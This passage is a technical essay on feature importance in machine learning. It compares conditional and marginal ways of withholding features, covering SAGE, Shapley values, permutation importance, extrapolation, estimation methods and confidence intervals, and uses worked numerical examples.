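Howard's construction company shows how much the fourth step can matter. The lowest rival bid was equally likely to be 800 or 1,000, and learning it was worth 100. Suppose the company also knows whether its rivals are busy, which they are half the time. The lowest rival bid is 1,000 with 90% probability when they are busy, and 800 with 90% probability when they are idle. The company now bids just under 1,000 when its rivals are busy, for an average profit of 450, and just under 800 when they are idle, for a profit of 300, so its overall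 average is 375. Learning the lowest rival bid raises that average to 400, so the information is worth 25. An adviser who assumed that the company would ignore whether its rivals are busy would still value the information at 100. The extra 75 is the average profit the company would lose by ignoring whether they are busy.

The second step is disputable because the trained function x1 contains no information about how X2 relates to X1. The conditional version has to take that relation from the population, so it evaluates the model as used by someone who knows how the features are related.

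Covert and colleagues compare the conditional version to a finding in psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that when people imagine a bad event turning out differently, they tend to replace a surprising detail with a more ordinary one. The conditional version likewise gives more weight to replacement values that are plausible given the known ones. This is weak support, because the way people assign blame may not be a good way to score a model.

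### The closest model to the original

Among all functions of the known features, the conditional version gives the predictions closest to the full model's. Let f_S be the conditional version's prediction and g any other function of the same known features. The difference between f and g has two parts:

f − g = (f − f_S) + (f_S − g)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the population gives:

E[(f − g)²] = E[(f − f_S)²] + E[(f_S − g)²]

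The product of the two parts averages to zero. Among cases with the same known values, f_S − g is constant, and f − f_S averages to zero because f_S is the average of f over those cases. The first term on the right doesn't depend on g, and the second is zero only when g equals f_S, so no other restricted model is as close to f.

For models that predict probabilities, Covert and colleagues prove the same result with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the extra cross entropy from using one set of probabilities when another is true. Suppose a model gives rain a 90% chance in half of the cases that share the same known values and a 50% chance in the other half. The single forecast with the lowest average divergence from these predictions is their average, 70%, with a divergence of 0.10. A forecast of 80% has an average divergence of 0.13.

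The result depends on measuring distance by squared differences. With absolute differences, the closest restricted model predicts the median of f among the matching cases instead of the average.

Covert and colleagues call their choice of the conditional version conservative, because a restricted model that departs further from f may make losing a feature look more harmful than it is. This is true for a good model but not for every model. If the model gives X1 three times its correct weight, the conditional version predicts 2.4·x2 without X1, and the importance of X1 is −1.08. The marginal version predicts 0, and the importance is −3. The marginal score is lower because predicting 0 is more accurate than predicting 2.4·x2, which retains the model's excessive weight.

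### Splitting the marginal score

In the running example, f is x1, f_S is 0.8·x2 and the marginal version predicts g = 0. The identity above then reads 1 = 0.36 + 0.64. These are distances from the model's output, but the same split applies to the loss if the model's errors average zero among cases with the same known values:

marginal importance = conditional importance + E[(f_S − g)²]

The 0.36 is the variance in X1 that X2 can't explain, which is unavoidable without X1. The 0.64 is the average square of 0.8·x2, the error from predicting 0 despite knowing X2. With a correlation of 0.99, the marginal score would still be 1, but only 0.02 of it would come from lost information.

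An optimal model always meets the condition on the errors, but other models can too. Suppose the outcome is 1.5·X1 − 0.4·X2 plus noise, and the model still predicts x1. Apart from the noise, its error is 0.5·(X1 − 0.8·X2), which averages zero for every value of X2. The importance of X1 is 0.72 under the conditional version and 1.36 under the marginal version, so the gap is again 0.64.

The split fails for the model that gives X1 twice its correct weight. Without X1, the best prediction is 0.8·x2. The conditional version predicts 1.6·x2 and the marginal version predicts 0, so both differ from it by 0.8·x2 and give X1 a score of 0. The two restricted models' predictions differ widely but are equally accurate.

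The split also assumes that the analyst averages the predictions before computing the loss. Ordinary and conditional shuffling differ by 1.28 in the running example, because shuffling adds random error.

### What the score measures for an optimal model

Under squared error, the conditional version turns an optimal model into the optimal model for fewer features, as the comparison with refitting showed. The same is true under cross entropy for a model that predicts probabilities. Suppose the true chance of rain is 90% on days with a front and 30% on other days, and a third of the days in April have a front. A forecaster who knows only that it is April should take the weighted average of the two chances, which is 50%, the true chance of rain on an April day.

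Covert and colleagues state that no other convention preserves optimality. The claim holds among rules that use only the model and the distribution of the features. For any function f, there could be an outcome for which f is optimal, and the best prediction of that outcome from the known features alone is the average of f given those features. A rule that doesn't use outcomes makes the same predictions whether or not f is optimal, so to preserve optimality it would have to predict this average for every f. The argument doesn't apply to refitting, because refitting uses the outcomes.

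Under some losses, the conditional version doesn't give the best possible prediction, even when the model is optimal. With absolute error, for example, the best prediction is the median. Suppose a switch is on half the time. When it is on, the outcome is always 10. When it is off, the outcome is 0 with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. The optimal model predicts 10 for on and 0 for off. If the switch's position is unknown, the conditional version averages these predictions to get 5, for an average loss of 5. Predicting 10 would give an average loss of only 3. An analyst who uses absolute error therefore can't rely on the results below.

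Under cross entropy, the lowest possible risk given the features in S is the entropy H(Y | X_S), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once those features are known. Withholding feature i from an optimal model while S stays known raises the risk by:

H(Y | X_S) − H(Y | X_S, X_i) = I(Y; X_i | X_S)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning feature i reduces uncertainty about the outcome for someone who already knows S.

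Under squared error, the lowest possible risk is the average variance of the outcome among cases with the same known values. The rise in risk is then:

E[Var(Y | X_S)] − E[Var(Y | X_S, X_i)] = E[Var(E[Y | X_S, X_i] | X_S)]

The right-hand side is the average variance of the best prediction when feature i is unknown. In the running example, it is 0.36.

To apply both formulas to the running example, let the noise have variance 1, and let the optimal model predict a bell curve for the outcome instead of a single number. The loss is minus the logarithm of the curve's height at the true outcome. Withholding X1 widens the correct curve from a variance of 1 to a variance of 1.36, and the risk rises by half the logarithm of 1.36, or 0.154. The marginal version uses a curve centred on 0 with a variance of 2, and the risk rises by 0.347. The difference of 0.193 is the average divergence between the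 two curves, so the marginal score splits as it did under squared error.

Conditional importances depend only on the population, so they are the same for every optimal model. Suppose X1 and X2 always have the same value. The models f(x) = x1 and f(x) = x2 then make identical predictions for every real case, and both can be optimal. The conditional version gives each feature a leave-one-out importance of 0 in both models, because knowing one feature makes the other redundant. The marginal version gives 1 to whichever feature the formula contains. Someone studying the population would not want the answer to depend on which formula the training algorithm happened to find.

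### Do the axioms of probability require it?

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues make a stronger claim, that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way of withholding features that agrees with the standard axioms of probability. Their proof makes these assumptions:

- Each restricted prediction estimates the outcome's probability, or its average, given the known values.
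- A single distribution over the features, q, underlies all the estimates.
- With every feature known, the estimate is the model's own prediction.

The probability of an outcome given the known values must then equal its probability given all the values, averaged over the possible withheld values. Each possible set of withheld values is weighted by its probability under q, given the known values. No other restricted prediction is consistent with both f and q. If q is the population's true distribution, the result is the conditional version.

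The marginal version can fail this test. For the model x1·x2 with a correlation of 0.8 between the features, it predicts 0.8 when neither feature is known and 0 when X1 is known, whatever the value of X1. No choice of q makes these predictions coherent, because the earlier prediction should be an average of the possible later ones, which are all 0.

But the axioms don't determine which q to use. The product of marginals passes the test with a q that treats all the features as independent. So does replacing every missing feature with zero, with a q under which every feature is always zero. Covert and colleagues call the true distribution "the natural choice", and it is for someone who wants to predict accurately in this population, but that aim doesn't come from the axioms.

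The test also has little bearing on leave-one-out importance, because when only one feature is missing, the marginal version makes the same prediction as the product of marginals, which is coherent. The conflict arises only in methods such as SAGE that withhold several features at once, and only for some models. For the running example's model, x1, the marginal version is coherent throughout.

A supporter of the marginal version can also reject the first assumption. If a restricted prediction describes how the function responds when someone sets its inputs, rather than what to believe about the outcome, the rules for coherent beliefs don't apply to it. The proof is valid, but it will persuade only people who already interpret a restricted prediction as a forecast.

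### Estimating an unknown distribution

The main practical objection to the conditional version is that nobody knows the conditional distributions. Each set of known features has a different one, and even the few used for leave-one-out importance must be estimated from limited data. The SAGE paper's experiments used marginal sampling, so their success isn't evidence that conditional scores are practical.

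A Gaussian estimator assumes that the features are jointly normal. The analyst estimates their averages, variances and correlations, and a formula then gives every conditional distribution. The method is fast, but it misses nonlinear relationships between features. A copula relaxes the assumption by modelling the dependence between features separately from the distribution of each one.

Nearest-neighbour estimators average the model's predictions over real cases that resemble the current one in the known features. They need no formula for the distribution, but close matches quickly become rare as the number of known features grows. If a match must fall within the closest tenth of cases on each of three independent features, only about one case in 1,000 qualifies.

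Generative estimators learn to produce realistic values for the missing features. Some use a single neural network that can fill in any combination of missing features.

Regression estimators approximate the conditional version without modeling the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. The analyst trains a second model, using squared error, to predict the first model's output from the known features. By the closest-model result, the best such model is the conditional version. The analyst can train a separate regression for each set of known features, or a single "surrogate" that also receives a list of which features are missing.

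Refitting predicts the outcome instead, so it estimates the conditional version only when the first model is optimal. Covert and colleagues describe another way to estimate it, which is to hide random features while training the original model so that it learns to predict from incomplete inputs. Which features are hidden must not depend on the case, because the pattern of missing features could then carry information itself.

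Separate regressions have been accurate but slow. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) tried to speed them up with TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a new dataset as part of its input and makes predictions without further training, so an analyst can reuse it for every set of known features.

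Their first test used eight jointly normal features, 1,000 training cases and a model with curved effects and interactions. Because they had generated the data, they could compute the correct attributions. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, but estimators that assumed normal or nearly normal features did better, as expected, because the features were normal. Those estimators became notably less accurate when the researchers repeated the experiment with features from a different distribution.

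On real data the correct answer is unknown, so Olsen and Christensen measured the average, across all sets of known features, of the squared difference between the full prediction and the estimated restricted prediction. Lower values are better. The table shows results for models of abalone (a shellfish), diabetes and wine.

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Wine, 11 features |
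| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average correlation between features | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Error when assuming independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 |
| Error of Gaussian estimator | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| Error of separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Error of separate TabPFN regressions, best variant | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.129 |

Assuming the features are independent amounts to using the marginal version. By the closest-model identity, each error is the information lost with the missing features plus the method's distance from the true conditional prediction. The information lost is the same for every method, and on the abalone data it can't be much more than 1.135, the lowest error in the table. So at least 87% of the 8.679 error comes from ignoring the correlations. These figures are for the models' outputs, not their losses, but a loss-based score needs the same restricted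 predictions.

The wine model was a random forest, whose predictions change in abrupt steps. On the wine data, TabPFN's variants had errors between 0.129 and 0.145, roughly twice the 0.071 of the separate random forests, and the worst variant did no better than assuming independence. These results conflict with Olsen and Christensen's statement that TabPFN is only marginally worse where it isn't the best method. TabPFN also did badly when it had to treat withheld features as ordinary missing values in one full dataset. One variant's error on the abalone data rose from 1.136 to 5.074. No estimator is best everywhere, so an analyst should compare several on cases kept out of training, which this error measure allows without knowledge of the true distribution.

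### How estimation error enters the score

Suppose an analyst predicts from x2 when X1 is missing but gets the slope wrong. With the correct slope of 0.8, the importance of X1 is 0.36. An estimated slope of 0.7 adds 0.1² to the risk and raises the score to 0.37. A slope of 0.5 gives 0.45, and a slope of 0 gives 1, which is the marginal score. For a model whose errors average zero given the known features, estimation error always raises a leave-one-out score by the average squared error in the restricted prediction, so small errors change the score little.

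In methods that withhold several features, a score is the difference between the risks of two restricted models. Each model has its own estimation error, so the score can be too high or too low.

The type of estimator affects the leave-one-out importance of a feature the model doesn't use, such as X2. If the estimator draws replacement values for X2, the importance is exactly 0, however bad the draws are. A regression estimator has to learn to reproduce x1 from the remaining features, and any error in doing so counts as importance for X2.

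Averaging over only n draws also inflates the score, by a factor of 1 + 1/n for an optimal model. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) removes this bias by splitting the draws into two independent batches and multiplying the errors of the two batch averages, instead of squaring the error of one average prediction. The random parts of the two errors are independent, so they cancel out of the product on average. This works for any model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead multiply the score by n/(n + 1), which relies on the model being optimal.

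### Confidence intervals

SAGE's intervals measure the error from random sampling inside the algorithm, so they narrow as it runs longer on the same data. They do not account for the uncertainty from having few cases or a poorly estimated distribution. Gnasso notes that Burk and colleagues declined to offer these intervals for statistical inference because nobody had established how often they contain the true value.

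Gnasso's method is meant to fill this gap for the conditional version. It splits the data into three parts and scores the cases in each part using a feature distribution estimated from the other two. A feature's importance is the average of its scores, and their spread determines the width of the interval. The loss compares the restricted prediction with the full prediction rather than with the outcome, so the scores measure contributions to accuracy only if the model is optimal.

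The intervals are valid in large samples if the error in the estimated distribution shrinks fast enough, which means it must more than halve when there are 16 times as many cases. This error enters the score squared, so its effect then falls to less than a quarter. Ordinary sampling noise falls to a quarter, so the error's effect eventually becomes negligible compared with the noise. Gnasso assumes this rate and does not prove it for the most flexible estimator he considers.

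He tested the intervals on simulated data with 500 cases and five jointly normal features. When the features were independent, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of runs. He then made the first two features correlated and ran 60 simulations at each level of correlation:

| Correlation | Intervals containing the true value, X1 | Intervals containing the true value, X2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
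| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

Gnasso reports that more data does not fix the intervals at high correlations, although the scores converge to the correct values. When correlations reach about 0.9, he recommends scoring the correlated features as a group or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data. That threshold looks too high. The intervals for X2 were already poor at 0.6, and in a separate simulation with a correlation of 0.8, the intervals contained the true values only 77% and 70% of the time. The method is least reliable for correlated features, which are the reason to use the conditional version.

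Assuming the wrong family of distributions biases the scores. In another simulation, two features moved together most strongly at low values, but the estimator assumed the symmetrical dependence of a normal distribution. The scores were off by about 0.1, and the intervals contained the true values in 80% and 88% of runs. Gnasso proves that this bias is at most proportional to the square root of the divergence between the true dependence and the closest dependence the estimator can represent. An analyst can't compute this bound without knowing the true dependence, but it implies that a nearly correct family causes only a small bias.

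He also scored a model of concrete strength with 800 cases. Age had an importance of 108, with a standard error of 5.6, and ash had an importance of 5.3, with a standard error of 1.3. All eight features were statistically significant. The gap between age and ash is large enough that their ranking is safe, but the standard errors may be too small because the method assumed the normal form of dependence.

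### Conditional scores for a poor model

The information results require an optimal model, and Covert and colleagues accept that real models are rarely optimal. For a poor model, the conditional score seems to describe neither the model nor the world. For example, the conditional version gives X1 a score of 0 in the model that gives X1 twice its correct weight, even though that model uses only X1 and X1 is worth 0.36 to an optimal model.

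The score still has a definite meaning. Covert and colleagues call it model-based predictive power: the accuracy that this model's predictions gain from the feature. Under squared error, it has three parts:

conditional importance = importance to the optimal model + avoidable error without the feature − avoidable error with it

Avoidable error is the model's risk minus the lowest risk possible with the same known features. When the model gives X1 twice the correct weight, its avoidable error is 1 with X1 known and 0.64 without it, so the score is 0.36 + 0.64 − 1 = 0. X1 carries information, but the model's weight on it is so large that knowing X1 doesn't improve accuracy. The marginal score for this model is also 0, so switching versions wouldn't help.

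The formula also limits how far a model's conditional leave-one-out importance can be from the feature's importance to an optimal model. Averaging over a missing feature can cancel some of the model's mistakes but can't add to them, so its avoidable error is never larger without the feature than with it. The model's score never exceeds the optimal model's, and it falls short by at most the model's total avoidable error. If a model's risk is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, each of its scores is at most 0.01 below the optimal model's.

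An analyst can't measure avoidable error directly, because the lowest possible risk is unknown. But if another model predicts better on the same cases, the first model's avoidable error is at least the difference in their average loss. An analyst who wants to learn about the population should then score the better model. If the analyst has to use the worse model, its conditional scores still show which features improve its predictions, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a feature carries little information.

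## The case for the marginal version

The conditional version depends on the correlation between X1 and X2, which is a fact about the population, not the trained function. Supporters of the marginal version object because they want a score to depend only on what the function does with its inputs.

### Setting an input and observing a feature

Janzing and colleagues make a causal argument for this preference. A program's inputs cause its output, so to find out how much one input matters, we should change that input and see what happens to the output. Comparing cases in which the input already differs may not isolate its effect, because other inputs may differ too.

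In the invented population of heights and weights, people who weigh 90 kg are 179.6 cm tall on average, which is 9.6 cm above the population average. The kilocalorie model's average prediction for them is 1,798, compared with 1,550 for the whole population. But 48 of the extra 248 kilocalories come from their height. If we set everyone's weight input to 90 kg and left the heights unchanged, the average prediction would be 1,750, and all of the 200-kilocalorie rise would come from weight. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = 90) for setting a variable to 90, to distinguish it from observing that the variable is 90.

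Janzing and colleagues separate a true feature, such as a person's actual weight, from the value fed to the program. The two are normally equal, but we can change the number in the weight field without changing the person. Real height and weight may share causes, such as childhood diet, but typing a number into one field has no effect on the other fields. Setting the known inputs therefore leaves the remaining ones at their usual joint distribution:

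E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the marginal version's restricted prediction.

Janzing and colleagues credit the main ideas to Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, which measures how inputs influence the outputs of automated decision systems. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) describes the basic measure, which replaces one feature's value with an independent draw from that feature's marginal distribution. This separates explicit use of the feature from use through correlated features. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) relies on a similar distinction in data privacy research, between changing a person's database entry and changing the person.

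The argument covers only how the model's inputs affect its output. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats this as a special case of a broader causal definition, in which real features may also affect one another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that marginal attributions capture only direct effects. If a gene raises a blood marker and the model uses only the marker, the gene gets no credit, although it is the root cause of the prediction.

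This objection is fair if the question is about the real world, but the conditional version doesn't reliably answer that question either. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) argues that conditional averaging introduces effects that don't exist, because it treats correlation as causation. In the kilocalorie example, it would treat a rise in weight as making people taller, and a rise in height as making them heavier. Someone who wants real-world effects needs to know how the features causally affect one another.

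### Scores for features the model doesn't use

Janzing and colleagues illustrate their argument with two bits that always match. The pairs 00 and 11 each have probability 1/2, and the model is f = x1, so X2 is unused. They attribute the output using Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could become known. With neither bit known, both versions predict 1/2. The contribution of X2 is then:

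| Order | Conditional version | Marginal version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X1 becomes known first, then X2 | x1 − x1 = 0 | x1 − x1 = 0 |
| X2 becomes known first, then X1 | x2 − 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 |
| Average | x1/2 − 1/4 | 0 |

The conditional average uses the fact that x2 equals x1. When both bits are 1, the output is 1/2 above its overall average. The conditional version gives 1/4 to each bit, while the marginal version gives the whole 1/2 to X1.

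Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had already described this problem as a failure of the Dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any unused feature. The Shapley value is known for satisfying this axiom, but the guarantee applies to the rule that assigns a restricted prediction to each set of known features. Under the conditional version, that rule's predictions depend on whether X2 is known, even though f doesn't depend on X2.

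Sundararajan and Najmi also found the problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on records of 442 patients with ten features. The model used only three of the features, but conditional attribution gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They warn that someone who has required a model to ignore a feature for fairness could wrongly conclude from such a score that the model uses it.

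Some of those scores may come from estimating the conditional distribution by averaging over patients with matching values. If every value in a patient's record is unique, the only match is that patient, and all ten features get equal scores whatever the function is. Better estimators avoid this. The two-bit example is stronger evidence, because it uses the exact distribution and the unused feature still gets a score.

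The numerical tests by Janzing and colleagues add little to the case for the marginal version. The tests used linear models and defined a feature's correct attribution as its weight in the model times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal attributions came closer to this standard than conditional ones, both on simulated data and on 10,299 records from a dataset of smartphone measurements. But for a linear model, this standard is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal attributions could differ from it only through sampling error. Anyone who prefers the conditional version would reject the standard.

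### From the output to the loss

Janzing and colleagues specify that Y in their diagrams is the output of the system, not a property of the external world. Their causal argument therefore includes no true outcome to compare predictions with, and a loss-based version needs one.

Suppose a clinic's scale develops a fault and sends the program the weights of other patients, chosen at random. The person who is 190 cm tall still weighs 90 kg and burns 1,870 kilocalories, but the program receives the wrong weight. This person's squared error, averaged over all the weights the program could receive, is 64,025 instead of 400. The difference is the causal effect of the fault on the loss. The average of this difference over everybody is the permutation importance of weight.

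The intervention changes the input but not the real outcome. The faulty scale changes only the prediction, whereas real weight gain would also change the kilocalories burned. The score therefore measures how much the model's accuracy relies on the connection between the real feature and the value the program receives. Burk and colleagues likewise describe loss-based scores as measures of reliance under a particular intervention scheme, and warn that the scores don't imply that the feature causes the outcome.

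This argument supports shuffling more directly than it supports averaging the predictions first. A program could receive a shuffled input, and the expected loss on such inputs is the loss the fault would cause. An average over many predictions is usually not a prediction the program makes in any one run. In the running example, the fault would raise the risk by 2, which is the score from ordinary shuffling. Averaging first gives a score of 1.

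The Dummy axiom also matters less for loss, because an unused feature has zero leave-one-out importance in both versions. The axiom distinguishes the versions only for methods that withhold several features at once, such as SAGE. Suppose the outcome in the two-bit example equals the first bit, X1. Knowing both bits then reduces the average squared error from 1/4 to 0. The conditional version of SAGE splits this reduction equally between the bits, while the marginal version credits all of it to X1.

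The causal argument still holds for a feature that the model does use. Suppose X1 and X2 are readings from two thermometers with a correlation of 0.99, and the model is f = x1. If we average first, the importance of X1 is 0.02 under the conditional version and 1 under the marginal version. The small score is right for an operator who would notice that the first thermometer had failed and estimate its reading from the second. It is far too low for a program that runs unattended, because f doesn't depend on X2, so the second thermometer can't make up for the failure.

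### A perfect model with enormous scores

The marginal version breaks the correlations between inputs, which produces unrealistic inputs, and critics doubt that a model's behaviour on them means anything. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. An analyst who shuffles pregnancy status to measure its importance will run the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

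A small example shows how much this can distort a score. Let X1 and X2 both always equal the same quantity X, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The outcome is also X, and the model is:

f = x1 + k·(x1 − x2)

On real data, x1 − x2 is always zero, so the model predicts perfectly for any k. When X1 is unknown, the marginal version predicts −k·x2, so the error is (1 + k)·X and the risk rises from 0 to (1 + k)². When X2 is unknown, it predicts (1 + k)·x1, and the risk rises to k². Under the conditional version, each feature determines the other, so the prediction stays perfect and both scores are 0.

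| k | Model | Marginal importance of X1 | Marginal importance of X2 | Conditional importance of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 11·x1 − 10·x2 | 121 | 100 | 0 |

All four models make the same prediction for every real case, but their marginal scores range from 0 to 121. When both features are withheld, every model predicts 0 and has a risk of 1. When k is 10, withholding X1 alone appears to raise the loss 121 times as much as withholding both features, so the score can't be the value of the information in X1. Shuffling gives even larger scores, 242 and 200.

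A linear model would rarely end up like this, because a large k raises the risk even when the features differ only slightly. If X1 and X2 have a correlation of ρ and the outcome is X1, the extra term adds 2(1 − ρ)·k² to the risk. With k at 10, that is 40 for a correlation of 0.8 and 2 for a correlation of 0.99, while predicting 0 for everyone has a risk of only 1. A training algorithm with enough data would remove such a term. The term could easily remain only at a correlation of about 0.9999, where it adds 0.02 to the risk. Even with identical features, an algorithm that penalizes the squares of the weights would choose k = −0.5.

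More flexible models, such as random forests and neural networks, are harder to constrain because they can fit the outcome closely where there are training cases and behave quite differently elsewhere.

### Experiments on extrapolation

Hooker and colleagues tested how much this matters, using simulated data for which they knew the right answer. Each case had ten features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise:

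| Feature | X1 to X5 | X6 | X7 | X8 | X9 | X10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 1 each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The features were independent except for X1 and X2, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. The researchers trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 cases and ranked the features by permutation importance. For the true function, this ranking matches the order of the weights, whatever the correlation.

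With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked X1 and X2 above the equally weighted X3, X4 and X5, and often above X9, which has a larger weight. The linear models still gave the correct ranking.

The researchers then lowered the weights of X1 and X2 to 0.8 and varied both the correlation and the number of cases, from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, correlation pushed X1 and X2 above X3, X4 and X5 in the ranking, even though those three now had larger weights. More data corrected this when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, more data lowered the average rank of X1 and X2, but never below 5. The correct average is 4, because ranks count up from the least important feature and the three features with a weight of 0.8 share places 3 to 5.

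Hooker and colleagues showed the mechanism in a simpler experiment. They trained random forests on 200 cases with two features whose correlation was 0.9. The outcome was X1 plus noise, so X2 had no effect on it. Each tree in a forest divides the possible inputs into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each one. Few or no cases combine a low x1 with a high x2, so a rectangle that covers this corner must also include cases where both features are low or cases where both are high. Which of these it includes varies from tree to tree. As a result, the forest's predictions in the empty corners change with x2, although among the real cases they depend almost entirely on x1. Shuffling X2 moves many cases into those corners, so X2 gets a higher score than it should.

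Neural networks trained on different samples made widely varying predictions away from the data, and this extra variation also raises the loss after shuffling.

The overemphasis on correlated features comes from combining shuffling with an imperfectly learned function. In an earlier version of the paper, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), Hooker and Mentch note that permutation importance doesn't have this problem when applied to the true function.

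Hooker and colleagues recommend conditional resampling or retraining instead. These methods avoid extrapolation by measuring a different quantity. Four of them ranked the features in the same order for all three kinds of model, but that order didn't match the order of the weights either. The methods give X1 and X2 lower scores as the correlation between them rises, because each feature can partly replace the other.

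The same difference complicates the paper's one real example, a random forest trained on hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features. Temperature ranked high under permutation importance but low when the researchers shuffled it and then trained a new forest. They warn that an analyst choosing features by permutation importance might keep temperature and drop the year. Extrapolation may have contributed to the gap between the two rankings, but temperature also overlaps with features such as the season, so retraining would lower its rank even if the original forest extrapolated perfectly.

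### Does the behaviour belong to the model?

A supporter of the marginal version can accept all these results. The forests do respond to X2 in the empty corners, so a positive score for X2 correctly describes them. Hooker and colleagues allow for this reply, because they treat the score as an estimate of what permutation importance would be for the true relation and explicitly set aside a "model audit", in which the analyst takes the trained model as fixed and summarizes its behaviour.

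The large scores at k = 10 are a useful warning for an auditor. If X1 and X2 are thermometer readings, the prediction rises by 11 degrees when the first thermometer reads one degree too high and falls by 10 when the second does. The conditional scores of 0 don't reflect this sensitivity. Unrealistic inputs do occur in practice, when a sensor fails, a clerk mistypes a number or an applicant lies on a form.

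Critics answer that training never constrained this behaviour. Every value of k fits the data equally well, so a model's value of k depends on incidental details of the training algorithm. A score that depends on k therefore can't describe anything the algorithm learned from the data, which is a decisive objection for someone studying the population.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) gives a formal version of this answer in an analysis of how errors in a model affect its importance scores. For SAGE with marginal sampling, but not with conditional sampling, the analysis needs an extra assumption to ensure that accuracy on real data carries over to permuted inputs. The paper calls this assumption strong because it limits how far the features can depend on one another. Without it, a model with zero risk can still have large marginal scores, as the k = 10 model does with scores of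 121 and 100.

Some critics conclude that analysts should stop using unrestricted shuffling. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call methods that use it flawed because of extrapolation errors, and propose conditional replacements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland reached a similar view of output-based attributions in risk management, where the marginal version can give implausibly large values to highly correlated features. Gnasso, more cautiously, calls extrapolation a "genuine cost" when the question is which features carry information, rather than what happens when someone intervenes on them.

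Gnasso's qualification is right, because a function can be dangerous in ways that nobody trained it to be, and an auditor needs to know. But the auditor should also ask whether shuffling resembles any likely fault. Shuffling simulates a drastic failure, in which every reading is replaced with one from an unrelated case. In the k = 10 example, shuffling the first thermometer's readings raises the risk by 242. If that thermometer instead reads too high by a tenth of a standard deviation, the risk rises by only 1.21. The marginal version is the right kind of measure for an audit, but the size of the score depends on the simulated fault, which the analyst may have chosen only because it is easy to simulate.

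A large marginal score also doesn't prove that the model extrapolates badly. Suppose shuffling gives a tall, heavy person a very low weight, and the model correctly predicts what a real person of that height and weight would burn. The prediction still counts as an error because the loss compares it with the heavy person's outcome. The model f = x1 in the running example extrapolates perfectly, yet its marginal score for X1 is far above the conditional one.

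### Unused features and proxies

Supporters of the conditional version respond to the Dummy axiom by arguing that a score for an unused feature can be informative. Suppose a lender removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcode, which is correlated with ethnicity. The model's decisions may still differ by ethnicity because postcode acts as a proxy for it.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement over whether to credit unused features the "indirect influence" debate. Adler and colleagues hold that information can influence a model through other features, so a method can be right to credit a feature the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi would call the same score misleading. It is misleading if taken to show which inputs the function uses, but not if taken to show what information its predictions contain.

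In the running example, let X2 be the excluded attribute and X1 the permitted feature. If neither is known, learning X2 reduces the risk by 0.64 under the conditional version and by 0 under the marginal version. If X1 is already known, learning X2 doesn't change the risk under either version. Leave-one-out importance therefore can't reveal a proxy. To detect one with a loss-based score, an analyst has to withhold X1 as well.

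Even then, a loss-based score detects a proxy only if the proxy changes accuracy. When the model gives X1 twice its correct weight, the conditional version's prediction from X2 alone, 1.6·x2, is no more accurate than predicting 0 for everyone. X2 scores 0, although the predictions depend heavily on the excluded attribute. An output-based attribution is a better choice for detecting discrimination here, because unequal treatment matters whether or not it improves accuracy.

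A score for X2 also doesn't identify the feature that acts as its proxy. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) offers a more direct test, which looks for a part of the program that is associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. The test measures influence as the marginal version does, by replacing that part's value with its value from another random case. In the running example, X1 meets both conditions, while X2 has no influence. An analyst can therefore check for proxies without scoring an unused feature, and also learn which input the lender needs to reconsider.

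## Dividing the loss among features that overlap or interact

Leave-one-out importance measures the effect of withholding one feature while all the others stay known, so it misses the effect of withholding several together. Suppose X1 and X2 are exact copies with variance 1, and the outcome equals their shared value. Under the conditional version, both features score 0 because each can be inferred from the other, but withholding both raises the risk from 0 to 1.

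Features that interact cause the opposite problem. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is their product, X1·X2. The model f = x1·x2 predicts perfectly. If either feature is missing, the outcome is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the best prediction is 0 and the risk is 1. Each feature therefore has a leave-one-out importance of 1. The scores sum to 2, but withholding both features raises the risk by only 1.

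Starting from no features and adding one doesn't help either. In the product example, one feature on its own is useless, so both would score 0. In the example with copies, each feature on its own removes all the error, so both would score 1. Averaging the two approaches gives a sensible answer in both examples:

| | Exact copies | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in risk from knowing both features | 1 | 1 |
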